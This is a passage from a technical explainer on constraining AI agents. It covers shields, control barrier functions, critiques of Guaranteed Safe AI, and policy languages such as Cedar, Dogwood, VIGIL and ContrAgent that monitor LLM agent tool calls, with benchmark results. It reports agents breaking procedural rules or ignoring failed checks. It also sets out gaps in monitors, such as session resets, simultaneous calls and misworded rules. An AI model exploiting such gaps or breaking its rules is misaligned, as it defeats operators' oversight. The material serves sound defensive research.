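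In their demonstration, wind displaced the drone with a probability of 5%, and the shields looked 20 steps ahead with ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower values of ε led to fewer crashes during training. With the two shields that tolerated some risk, the drone also learned faster and earned higher rewards than with no shield or with ε set to 0, which sent it the long way around a building.

### Continuous quantities

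The tank's real level varies continuously. Dividing it into one-litre bands makes the game finite, but the shield must then allow for the worst case in each band, so it blocks closing the valve at 3.5 litres, even though three seconds of draining would leave half a litre. Könighofer and colleagues list several ways to avoid this, including specifications that contain arithmetic, so that a program can derive a condition such as "level above 3" directly.

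Control engineers have a counterpart for quantities that change smoothly, the control barrier function. They describe the system by an equation for how its state x changes under a control input u:

`dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u`

They then choose a function h that is zero or positive exactly in the states they want to stay in. A filter between the agent and the machine enforces this inequality at every moment, with a positive constant α:

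`∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)·u) ≥ −α·h(x)`

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The inequality lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. Among the inputs that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the agent's request:

`minimise ‖u − u_agent‖² over the available inputs u that satisfy the inequality`

For a tank with an adjustable valve and no three-second rule, take h = 100 − x and α = 0.1 per second. In the worst case, when nobody draws water, the inequality becomes u ≤ 0.1 · (100 − x). If the agent requests 2 litres per second when the tank holds 95 litres, the filter reduces the inflow to 0.5 litres per second. At 80 litres or below, the request passes unchanged. A second inequality would protect the lower limit.

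The filter solves only a small problem at each moment, but an engineer or a learning algorithm must first find a barrier function h for which a suitable input always exists. For a car approaching a wall, h can't be just the distance to the wall. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, the car needs 25 metres to stop, so h has to subtract the braking distance. For a shield, the rounds of removal find the states from which a safe action is always available.

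### One wrong transition

Before a program can compute a shield, people have to specify which states are safe, which actions the agent can take, and how the environment can respond to each action. The environment's responses are usually the hardest to specify correctly, and omitting just one can invalidate the safety guarantee.

Suppose a plumber fits a pump that delivers 3 litres per second and nobody updates the shield's model of the tank. The shield still permits the agent to open the valve when the tank holds 93 litres. The level then rises to 96, 99 and 102 litres, and the tank overflows.

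After the first of those seconds, the level is 96 litres, but the model allows at most 95. The construction in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* counts any run that departs from the model as won by the agent, because the agent only has to cope with environments that fit the model. From then on, the shield treats every action as safe and permits it. It would be more sensible to use the departure to trigger an alarm.

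The refund desk has the same problem with the employees who approve payees. If the model sets no limit on how long approval takes, the shield has to block every promise to an unapproved payee, even in the morning, because of the same-day payment rule. To allow morning promises, someone has to add an assumption to the model, such as that an employee approves every request made before three o'clock. That model doesn't include refusals. If an employee refuses a request after the agent has promised payment, the agent will have to break either the same-day rule or the rule against paying unapproved payees by midnight.

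Shielding also assumes that the shield has an accurate reading of the current state. If a vision system mistakes a building for open sky, a correct model doesn't help.

### Scaling the model up to the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of design to powerful AI systems in general. Its framework has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The water tank's shield is a small-scale example of this framework.

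Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect ranks low. Causal models that machine learning helps to write and human experts fully audit rank higher, and models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws rank higher still. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, but for an AI that deals with people or the economy, they expect that machine learning will have to do much of the modelling. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models as they act, and cites early work in which researchers could measure the learned model's error.

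Small errors in the model add up over many steps, however. Dalrymple and colleagues show that, in a simple case where the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof based on it holds in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

The main objection is that nobody can build an adequate model of the settings that matter most. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk of Mars mission failure to software. Dickson argues that guarantees about the physical world will at best cover rough approximations over short periods.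 For instance, predicting precisely whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a human body for years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

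*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be imprecise as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. The essay suggests that one could rule out a virus infecting people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pairing might let it into a cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. Likewise, the guarantee from the tank model with an inflow of up to 5 litres per second holds even though the model is wrong about the pump.

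The disagreement is about whether a model of an open setting can be sound without allowing for so many possibilities that every action is forbidden. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the idea that this is feasible for real applications "risible". Another asks what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like. Dalrymple and colleagues model each person as a set of possible behaviours and require safety under all of them. But if the set has to include everything a person might do after reading a message, the model resembles the tank model with 33 litres per second, and hardly any message would pass. The essay largely concedes this, and considers the approach unpromising for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, but better suited to electrical grids and supply chains.

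Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more general replies. The first is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and a real advantage over a test suite whose assumptions nobody has written down. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This reply is weaker, because an AI may predict people well enough to manipulate them without anyone being able to extract a model that experts can audit. Even a model that predicts well what will probably happen may not rule out unlikely outcomes, as a safety bound must.

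The essay also proposes to compare incoming observations with the model and switch to a more conservative backup controller when they disagree. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the comparison tests this, so it is useful despite the first commenter's objection that a guarantee would make it pointless. But the test may come too late. With the new pump, the alarm goes off at 96 litres, two seconds before the three-second rule allows the valve to close. The tank overflows unless the backup controller may break that rule, which wears out the valve a little. A backup therefore needs its own margin for error, and someone has to decide beforehand which rules it may break.

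The best-known attempt to put the framework into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since changed direction. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving so fast that the programme no longer needed to train specialised ones. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann added that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and its first application is cybersecurity. Neither document gives the difficulty of modelling the world as the reason. Still, Dickson's objection has the least force for software, because a program's code, unlike a city or a human body, is already a formal object.

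### Shields for language-model agents

Several systems for language-model agents are called "shields" or do a similar job, but few contain a model of the environment. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) compares a number of them. AgentSpec enforces rules written by people, which can refer to earlier calls, so it is an enforcing monitor. Progent checks each call's arguments against rules that a language model may rewrite during the run. DynaGuard is a language model that judges calls. By that description, none of the three works out in advance whether a permitted call leads to a dead end.

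*MENTOR*, published in October 2026, starts from a procedural manual, such as a company's rules for booking business trips. Language models translate the manual into temporal formulas and constraints on the arguments of tool calls. In the running example, the agent must check the distance before booking, must not book a flight for a trip under 500 kilometres, and must eventually make a booking. A program turns the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses a tool and the environment determines the outcome, such as "under 500 kilometres" or "booking confirmed".

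The program uses this game to compute which tools are unsafe in each state and which make progress towards an unfulfilled duty. An attempt to finish without a booking counts as unsafe, because the duty is still unfulfilled. While the agent runs, *MENTOR* tracks its calls and their outcomes in the game, and a second language model matches free-text results to the game's outcomes. *MENTOR* blocks unsafe calls and suggests a permitted one. If it can access the agent's word-by-word probabilities, it can also make the agent less likely to write unsafe calls.

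The game serves as the environment model. It is built from the manual and the tool descriptions, so it includes the outcomes that the rules mention but not the circumstances in which they occur. This is enough for prohibitions, since the agent can always refrain from a forbidden call, but not for duties. An airline could reject every booking, and then no strategy would fulfil the duty to book. Anand and colleagues describe a call as safe if a compliant way to complete the run still exists after it. Könighofer and colleagues have a stronger requirement, that the agent can comply whatever the environment does. In one set of experiments, *MENTOR* also let the agent finish after 25 calls even if duties remained unfulfilled.

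For the refund desk, a game built only from the shop's rules and tool descriptions would not include working hours. If the shield required only that approval be possible, it would permit the agent's promise at six in the evening, when nobody is left to approve the payee. If it had to assume that approval might never come, it would block the same promise at nine in the morning. Someone would have to add the employees' schedule to the game for the shield to distinguish these two cases.

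Another gap arises because the game covers only the choice of tool, while a separate solver checks the arguments. The game may therefore lead the agent towards a booking before the solver finds that no permitted arguments exist for it.

*MENTOR* nonetheless improves compliance considerably. Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs complied with the manual and completed the task. On 47 tasks from company operations, the small open model Gemma 4 rose from 51% to 72%, and GPT-5.4 mini rose from 62% to 77%. On retail tasks adapted from *τ²-bench*, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 21% to 40%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 23% to 26%. Because unfinished tasks also count as failures, these scores don't measure violations alone. They are still far from the drone's record of no collisions, achieved in a simulated world that its shield's model described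 exactly.

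## Languages for stating what an agent may do

A shield needs a model of its environment, which people rarely have for settings such as a refund desk. They can still write rules for an enforcing monitor, and since 2025 researchers and Amazon's cloud division have published several languages for these rules. The languages differ mainly in what a rule can refer to. This determines which rules a shop can state, how fast a program can check them, and whether another program can search them for mistakes.

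### The parts of a rule

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, give a very short example. A user asks an assistant to send $100 to Bob, and the assistant must ask for confirmation unless Bob is family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Any such rule depends on six things, some of which are out of sight here:

- a fixed vocabulary of actions and objects, so that `Transfer` names something the host can intercept;
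- typed arguments, so that the checker compares an amount as a number and not as text;
- predicates with a defined source, such as an address book for `is_to_family_member`;
- a condition that combines the predicates;
- a response, such as blocking the action, asking a person, replacing the action or logging it;
- a default for actions that no rule matches.

Mistakes in a rule's vocabulary are easy to miss. If a shop forbids `refunds` but the tool is called `refund`, the rule never applies. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), guards against this with a schema. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, the schema lists who can act, the actions, the objects and the background facts, and a validator checks that every rule refers only to these. According to Cedar's documentation, however, validation is optional, and rules that fail it can still run.

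The source of a predicate matters just as much. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) separates predicates that the agent's actions determine, such as which tool it calls with which arguments, from those that its environment determines, such as tool results and permissions. At the refund desk, a successful result from `authenticate` is evidence of the customer's identity, but an argument `authenticated: true` in a refund call is not, because the model wrote it.

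Defaults matter most when something changes, such as when the shop adds a voucher tool and nobody updates the rules. AgentSpec, the language of Wang and colleagues, would let the agent use the tool freely, because it intervenes only when a rule matches. Cedar would block the tool, because it denies a request if no permit rule applies or if any forbid rule does (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024).

Cedar also ignores any rule that causes an error. Skipping a permit rule is safe because it can only lead to more denials. But if a forbid rule looks up a fraud flag that is missing from the customer's record, Cedar skips the rule, and a general permit may let the refund through. Sankar and colleagues' guardrail, by contrast, denies the call after any error.

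### Four kinds of rule for the refund desk

Rules need more machinery the further they reach beyond the pending call:

| What the rule refers to | Example |
|---|---|
| The current action alone | A single refund may not exceed $200. |
| Data from earlier events | The agent may pay a new payee only after an employee has approved that account. |
| Elapsed time | An identity check is valid for 15 minutes. |
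| The meaning of free text | The agent may not refund to a card that the customer describes as stolen. |

A checker without memory can enforce the refund limit. The payee rule needs a checker that stores approvals and matches account numbers across events. The identity rule also needs trustworthy timestamps, because the permission can lapse while the agent does nothing. The stolen-card rule needs someone or something to interpret what the customer wrote.

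The host can change a rule's class by changing what data it attaches to a call. "Refund only to the original payment method" can be checked from the current call alone if the host attaches the order's record to every refund call. Otherwise, the checker has to store what an earlier lookup returned.

### AgentSpec and its Python predicates

An AgentSpec rule applies when its trigger occurs and all its predicates are true. It can then stop the agent, ask the user, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider. The predicates are Python functions that can receive the user's request and the run so far, so AgentSpec can express all four refund rules, but only because Python can. The rule itself shows only a predicate's name, such as `is_to_family_member`, so a reader has to open the code to learn who counts as family.

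Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three domains. In one, a coding agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. It tried to run Python in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories (58 attempts), the agent's code did not contain the flaw that the instructions asked for, so the rules had nothing to flag. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the attempts. Most of the misses involved code that could leak secrets indirectly. The researchers reviewed the 333 flagged programs and found 58 of them harmless.

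The second test used an agent that controls a robot arm. One dangerous instruction was to fill a mug with water and pour it over a laptop. Without rules, the agent carried out 79% of the dangerous instructions in the hazard category with the highest rate. With rules, it carried out none in any category, and its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. A single rule, which allows pouring only onto listed objects such as houseplants, prevented 96 of the dangerous scenarios. In the third test, self-driving software was run through eight traffic scenarios, such as entering an intersection on a red light, and complied with the rules in every run.

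Evaluating the predicates took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents ran for 10 to 25 seconds. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests. They showed that short rules can stop known hazards with little delay, but they did not show that people will think of the hazards in advance.

### The payee rule in Cedar and Dogwood

A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action, optionally under conditions. The refund limit is easy to write (this and the next two examples shorten the names):

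```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 200 };
```

Cedar evaluates each request separately. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that this is deliberate and that developers often pair Cedar with a store of facts about users and objects.

In return, a program can analyse the rules exactly. Suppose the shop tidies up its rules and wants to know whether their effect has changed. *How We Built Cedar* describes a tool that translates the old and new rules into logical formulas and has a solver search for a request that one set allows and the other denies. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the two sets always give the same decision. *Cedar* (2024) explains that its designers limited the language to keep this translation exact. AWS says in a blog post about agents that this matters because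 rules help at scale only if people can reason about them more easily than about the agent.

The payee rule shows what Cedar lacks:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.payeeApproved };
```

Another program has to record the approvals, match them to accounts and set `payeeApproved`. If that program accepts any approval in the run, as the monitor in Kekatos and colleagues' example did, the shop will still pay the wrong account even though Cedar evaluates its rule correctly.

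In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on past events. The same rule becomes:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h Action::"approve"::response {
    eventResource: resource,
    input.account: context.input.account,
    output.approved: true }
};
```

The `approve` tool asks an employee for a decision and returns it. The condition holds if, within the last 24 hours, that tool returned an approval for the account in the pending payment. In both versions, payees already on record need a separate permit. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Dogwood's interpreter turns such a condition into an extra field, fills it in from the event history and passes it to Cedar. Dogwood therefore automates the record-keeping that the shop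 has to handle itself in the Cedar version.

Dogwood still cannot fully express the shop's rule, which sets no time limit on approvals. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition on Amazon's service can refer only to events from the current session and the last 24 hours. An approval from Monday therefore doesn't cover a payment on Wednesday. For older approvals, the shop needs the Cedar version and a database.

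The rule also lets the agent use one approval for any number of payments within 24 hours. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to make approvals single-use by adding a condition that no payment has completed since the last approval. But if the agent makes two payment calls at once, the rule permits both because neither payment has completed. Checking for payment requests instead of completed payments does not help, because each payment's own request would block it. The host can avoid the problem by processing payments one at a time.

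InfoQ describes a similar problem with spending limits. Three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 all pass under a $5,000 limit that adds up completed transfers. Changing one word of the rule, so that it adds up requested transfers instead, blocks the third.

Dogwood's added expressiveness has other drawbacks. InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't support temporal conditions, and that checks may take longer as the event log grows. Rules about the spread of information are also awkward to express. If an agent copies a secret from file to file, a Dogwood rule can follow only a fixed number of copies, whereas *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label that travels with the data.

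### What Amazon has deployed

Cedar rules for agents became generally available on Amazon's agent platform in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Temporal policies, written in Dogwood, now run there in 16 regions. A policy engine can have up to 25 temporal policies, and each policy can use at most three temporal operators. Customers can first run a rule in a mode that only logs its decisions.

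The calling program chooses the session ID, and a new session starts with an empty history. A rule that requires an earlier event still works in a new session. The payee rule, for example, blocks the payment because the history contains no approval. But a limit on the number of refunds starts again from zero, so AWS warns against relying on such limits to stop a determined caller.

Anyone can download Dogwood, but AWS intends its reference interpreter for exploring and testing the language, not for production. By late November, AWS had also announced on its open-source blog an engine that runs locally and a sandbox for agents, both based on Dogwood. Dogwood does not yet support rules about what an agent must eventually do, but they are on the roadmap.

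### Adding data and clocks to temporal logic

Dogwood's temporal conditions are based on part of an older and more general language, metric first-order temporal logic. It adds two things to the temporal operators introduced earlier. "First-order" means that formulas can contain variables and phrases such as "for every account". "Metric" means that operators can carry time limits. For events with timestamps t₁, t₂ and so on, the definition of "once" becomes:

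`once[a, b] F` is true at event i if F is true at some event j ≤ i with `a ≤ tᵢ − tⱼ ≤ b`

The identity rule is then:

`always, for every customer c: (read_order(c) → once[0, 15 min] authenticated(c))`

The full logic can also look ahead, as in "a receipt follows every refund within an hour".

This generality makes monitoring harder. The condition `not approved(p)` is true of every account number that nobody has approved, so a program cannot list the matches. Practical monitors therefore accept only formulas in which another condition, such as `pay(p)`, first narrows p to a few values. Without a time limit, the monitor may also have to store every approval forever, so Dogwood's 24-hour maximum looks more sensible.

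Sankar and colleagues use a smaller language of this kind, with the operators "previous", "once" and "since", each with a time window. They proved that their evaluator gives the answer the logic defines for every formula and every history. This excludes evaluation errors for every rule, whatever its purpose.

### VIGIL and constraint solving

VIGIL, the monitor by Li and colleagues, offers six ready-made forms of rule:

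- something never happens;
- one event requires an earlier one;
- one event requires a later one;
- the later event must come within a set number of steps;
- a matter must be resolved by the end of the run;
- something is forbidden from one event until another.

Variables link the events. The payee rule uses the second form, with x standing for the account:

`prec(a ∈ {pay} ∧ account = x, a ∈ {approve} ∧ account = x)`

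Because the trace is finite, a program can replace "some earlier event" with a list. For the payment in event 6 of the refund desk's trace, the rule becomes "event 1 approved account 9052, or event 2 did, or event 3 did", and so on up to event 5. A constraint solver then tests whether this is consistent with the recorded facts. If event 5 had approved account 9025 instead, every item on the list would be false. The solver would report a contradiction and trace it to event 6, the call to block. (Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), also uses a solver, but while the model is still writing the call.)

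VIGIL can't express the 15-minute rule, because its time limits are measured in events, not minutes. It also has no "greater than", so a rule against refunds over $200 would have to list every amount above $200 that occurs in the run.

Li and colleagues compared four methods on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule:

| Method | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
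| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

They attribute AgentSpec's low score to its focus on one pending action at a time. But Wang and colleagues give AgentSpec's predicates a record of the run so far, so a programmer could have written the missing checks in Python. The comparison shows how much built-in ways to refer to earlier events help, not what AgentSpec can express in principle. VIGIL and AgentSpec scored nearly the same on two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation.

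The solver took 0.27 seconds per run, and a language model took another 4 seconds to translate written instructions into rules. Developers could do the translation once and store the rules.

VIGIL also found agents violating rules in instruction packages that companies had published. A package from the software company Databricks tells agents to stop if its command-line tool is older than a certain version. One agent used the tool even though its version check had failed. This broke a "requires an earlier event" rule, although no single command looked wrong. Li and colleagues confirmed 34 violations from 44 alerts across 216 runs. They replaced external tools with stubs that only logged the calls, so the commands had no real effect.

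### Contracts between an agent and its environment

In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues published ContrAgent, a system that uses contracts with two parts. The assumption states what the environment must provide, such as valid refund limits from a policy service. The guarantee states what the agent must do if the assumption holds, such as keep refunds within those limits. If something goes wrong, the operator can see whether the environment or the agent failed.

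Both parts are temporal formulas over a fixed list of predicates, such as "this tool was called", "this argument is at most 42" or "the caller has this permission". In the paper's example, a guarantee requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent obtains approval and then proposes a $50 refund, the call violates the guarantee and ContrAgent blocks it. ContrAgent can also redirect the agent to a safe alternative or pass the decision to a person.

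The formulas have no quantifiers such as "for every account". A rule can instead compare a payment with an account number stored earlier, but this works better when one approval is outstanding than when several are.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on seven customer-service domains with 40 tasks each. Some tasks were permitted by the written procedure and others were not. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, they measured:

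| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. The benchmark favours ContrAgent in one respect by supplying each procedure as a tree of explicit conditions, which Xiao and colleagues could compile directly. An organisation whose procedures are written in prose has to produce those conditions first.

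ContrAgent also searches for conflicts by testing whether any run could satisfy all the contracts together. This catches a contract that requires an approval in every run alongside one that bans the approval tool. The test as described misses conflicts that arise only in some runs. For example, one contract might require the agent's next action after a refund to be a receipt, while another requires it to be a log entry. A run without refunds satisfies both, so the test finds no conflict, but ContrAgent would reject every call after the first refund.

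### Choosing a language

The following table shows how each language handles the four refund rules:

| Language | Refund limit | Approved account | 15-minute identity check | Card described as stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Python function | Python function | Python function | Python function or another model |
| Cedar | yes | if the host supplies the fact | if the host supplies the fact | if the host supplies the fact |
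| Dogwood on AWS | yes | within 24 hours and one session | yes, within one session | only with a suitable text filter |
| VIGIL | by listing amounts | yes | no, counts events | text patterns |
| ContrAgent | yes | by comparison with a stored account | no, counts actions | text patterns |
| Metric first-order temporal logic | yes | yes | yes | if the host supplies the fact |

None of these languages interprets free text by itself. A rule can use a language model for this, as in *Sapien*. On Amazon's service, a rule can include the result of a text filter, such as one that checks for account numbers. The rest of the rule remains exact, but the verdict is only as reliable as the model or filter.

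Speed is rarely the deciding factor. ContrAgent took 0.16 milliseconds per call in another test, and its overhead per event doesn't grow with the length of the run. Xavier and colleagues also report constant overhead per event for their automata. Even VIGIL's solver is fast compared with a typical model call.

A bigger concern is that more expressive languages tend to be harder to analyse. Tools can compare two sets of Cedar rules exactly, but to do the same for AgentSpec they would have to analyse arbitrary Python, which no program can do in general. A shop that uses Dogwood can keep some of Cedar's advantage by putting conditions on history only in forbid rules, which can only reduce what the Cedar rules allow. If an analysis of the Cedar rules alone proves that they never allow a refund over $200, this remains true after the shop adds the forbid rules.

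Some rules are easier to write and read than others. "Formerly within 24 hours" is readable after a short explanation. A limit of three transfers in five minutes is harder to follow, because the version in Amazon's documentation introduces a number n, counts points in time and compares the count with n. The open-source language has shorthand for such counts. *Cedar* reports that its language is at least as readable as two competitors, but calls this judgement subjective.

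### Why not write ordinary code?

A programmer could enforce the payee rule without learning any of these languages. The tool's code would keep a set of approved accounts, as Schneider's automaton does, and check it before each payment. This takes a few lines of code, and the agent kits from OpenAI and Anthropic already provide a place to put them. Even in AgentSpec, the predicates are ordinary code.

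The reasons for using a special language are shared semantics and reuse. Even a simple spending limit requires decisions about whether to count failed payments, whether to count the pending one, and what to do if a record is missing. If every team writes its own code, each team makes these decisions separately, perhaps without noticing. With a shared language, its designers make them once, and a proof like Sankar and colleagues' then covers every rule written in it.

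A separate specification can also be used both to block live calls and to score old recordings, as Xiao and colleagues did with the same kind of contract. On recordings from 23 models, the contracts raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of the safe runs for 19 of the models. On *τ²-bench*, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, in all four attempts, but in each of those tasks at least one attempt broke a procedural rule. If the checks were scattered through a tool's code, someone would have to extract them before they could learn this.

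A shared language doesn't prevent mistakes, such as the one word that makes the spending limit fail. The predicates are also still ordinary code, so someone has to write and test the function that decides whether a payee is new. For one agent with three rules, a few well-tested lines of code are probably the better choice. The case for a shared language is stronger when several teams share the rules, or when auditors who don't maintain the tools have to check them.

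## Whether the specification says what was meant

The refund desk's authentication rule, `always (read_order → once authenticated)`, contains a mistake that would remain in any specification language. Suppose customer C17 authenticates and then asks about order 1190, which belongs to C18. The agent reads the order and tells C17 the delivery address. The monitor permits the call because somebody has authenticated. Its verdict has been "satisfied" since C17 authenticated, so the shop may already have switched the monitor off.

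The shop meant the customer who owns the order. Like the payee rule, the formula needs a variable, here for the customer:

`always, for every customer c: (read_order(c) → once authenticated(c))`

### Other ways to fail with a perfect monitor

Sometimes every rule is right but none covers what happens. The customer with the broken kettle gets $40 back on card 4401, then writes an hour later that the money hasn't arrived. The agent refunds order 1182 a second time. The customer has authenticated, the card is the original one and there is no new payee, so the monitor correctly finds no violation, and the shop has lost $40. Denying everything that no rule permits, as Cedar does, would block a tool that the rules forgot to mention, but it would not block the second refund, because the shop permits refunds.

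Rules can also conflict. Suppose the shop promises to refund every accepted return within 14 days, and a customer has since closed the account behind card 4401. The bank rejects the refund. The agent proposes refunding the customer's new card, but the monitor correctly blocks that because it isn't the original payment method. The shop then misses its 14-day deadline. The two rules are compatible for almost every order, so ContrAgent's conflict test would not detect this conflict.

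A single rule can also block legitimate work. If an agent must authenticate a customer's account before looking up an order, it can never look up an order from someone who bought as a guest, because that person has no account.

A program can search for conflicts between rules without any information about what the shop wants. To find a misstated rule, it must compare the rule with a second statement of what the shop intended. A missing rule goes unnoticed unless someone asks about the harm it should have prevented.

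### How well language models translate policies

Most organisations write their policies in prose, and a language model can turn prose into formal rules in seconds. These rules can be valid but still have the wrong meaning. A validator will report a misspelled tool name, for example, but not the faulty authentication rule, which is valid.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) calls specification the bottleneck in making agents safe by formal methods. It cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the right meaning, although syntactic validity was high. Those figures are now out of date because they come from 2024 models. The models were also translating planning problems (a starting situation, the available actions and a goal), not rules for tool calls.

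The survey is more useful for its assessment of the evidence. Dantas and colleagues fixed their search terms and criteria in advance, searched six databases in late May 2026, screened 71 records and kept 38 studies. One reviewer did the screening, and three authors checked it by independently screening a repeated search. Their agreement was good (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Dantas and colleagues rated the risk of bias as low for 6 studies, moderate for 14 and high for 12. The other 6 made no empirical claim about verification to rate. AgentSpec's evaluation is in the moderate group, which consists of peer-reviewed papers with hand-picked tests and no independent replication.

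They then graded the survey's nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine for the certainty of evidence. Seven got the lowest grade, "very low", because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains. This grade means that further studies will probably produce substantially different numbers, not that the claims are false.

Later studies have done so for translation, though with different formal languages and tests. The search ended before *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* came out in June 2026. That paper started from 88 written rules for agents that handle medical records. Another research group had drafted the rules with a language model and expanded them by hazard analysis, which works backwards from possible harms and is a sensible way to look for missing rules. That group had written guardrails by hand for 23 of the 88.

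In the June pipeline, one model writes Cedar rules. Cedar's tools reject rules that are malformed, contradictory or without effect, and a second model judges whether the rest match the text. The experiment replayed recorded runs through the finished rules. A model had copied some of these rules from the earlier guardrails' code. No run recorded with the handwritten guardrails on broke any of the 23 rules, but the Cedar rules still blocked 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks.

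The paper attributes the extra blocks to broader coverage of the 88 rules, which may be right, but rules that were too strict would produce much the same numbers. In 86 of the 300 runs the agent tried to write to a medical record, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of them. A single rule against all writing would have blocked all 86. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. The benchmark behind the recordings has no safety policy, so its agents may have had no reason to do either. The paper also warns that developers who get overly narrow policies end up disabling the protection entirely.

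### Fixing the meaning first

*AutoCedar* measures meaning directly. Its system has the requirements approved piece by piece before a model writes any policy:

1. A program splits the text into sentences, and a model proposes a short formal condition for each requirement.
2. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves or rejects each condition.
3. The program combines the approved conditions into "floors" (requests that the policy must allow) and "ceilings" (the most that it may allow).
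4. A model writes the policy, and a solver checks that the requests it allows lie between the two: `floor ⊆ policy ⊆ ceiling`.
5. If the check fails, the model learns whether to tighten or loosen the policy, gets a concrete request as a counterexample where there is one, and tries again.

In the paper's example, a musician lets band members and the producer download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. As a test, the researchers deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy. The solver returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, and the program prompted the model to tighten the policy.

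A mistake like the shop's authentication error is also possible in this example. If the formal vocabulary gives each user a role such as "band member", a member of any band may download the album. No later check can detect this, so the reviewer has to catch it when approving the vocabulary.

To measure meaning, the researchers needed policies that were known to be right. They produced 200 of them from structured descriptions, had a model turn each description into ordinary prose, and asked whether the system could recover an exactly equivalent policy from the prose. In a second test, they took requirements documents for a university, a conference and a hospital system and checked individual requests. GPT-6-Luna did the writing in every case, either directly or within AutoCedar:

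| Measure | Direct generation | AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to the reference (of 200) | 132 | 178 |
| Requests that the generated vocabulary could express (of 316) | 253 | 270 |
| Requests decided correctly (of 316) | 109 | 268 |

The hospital documents show that a well-formed policy can still make wrong decisions. Direct generation produced a vocabulary that could express 189 of the 208 requests, more than AutoCedar's could. But its actions were broad and generic, which blurred the distinctions the rules depend on, and it decided only 51 of the 189 correctly.

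AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 policies, and all 197 passed the solver's checks, including 19 that were wrong. In each of those 19, the floors or ceilings were mistaken, and the solver checked the policy against them. In 17 of the 19, a floor required the policy to allow something that the reference policy denies, which is usually more dangerous than denying something it allows.

These results are still much better than the old planning figures suggest, but real documents are messier than the 200 test cases. The version in which people do the reviewing has not yet been evaluated, and the 19 errors suggest that the review is the important step.

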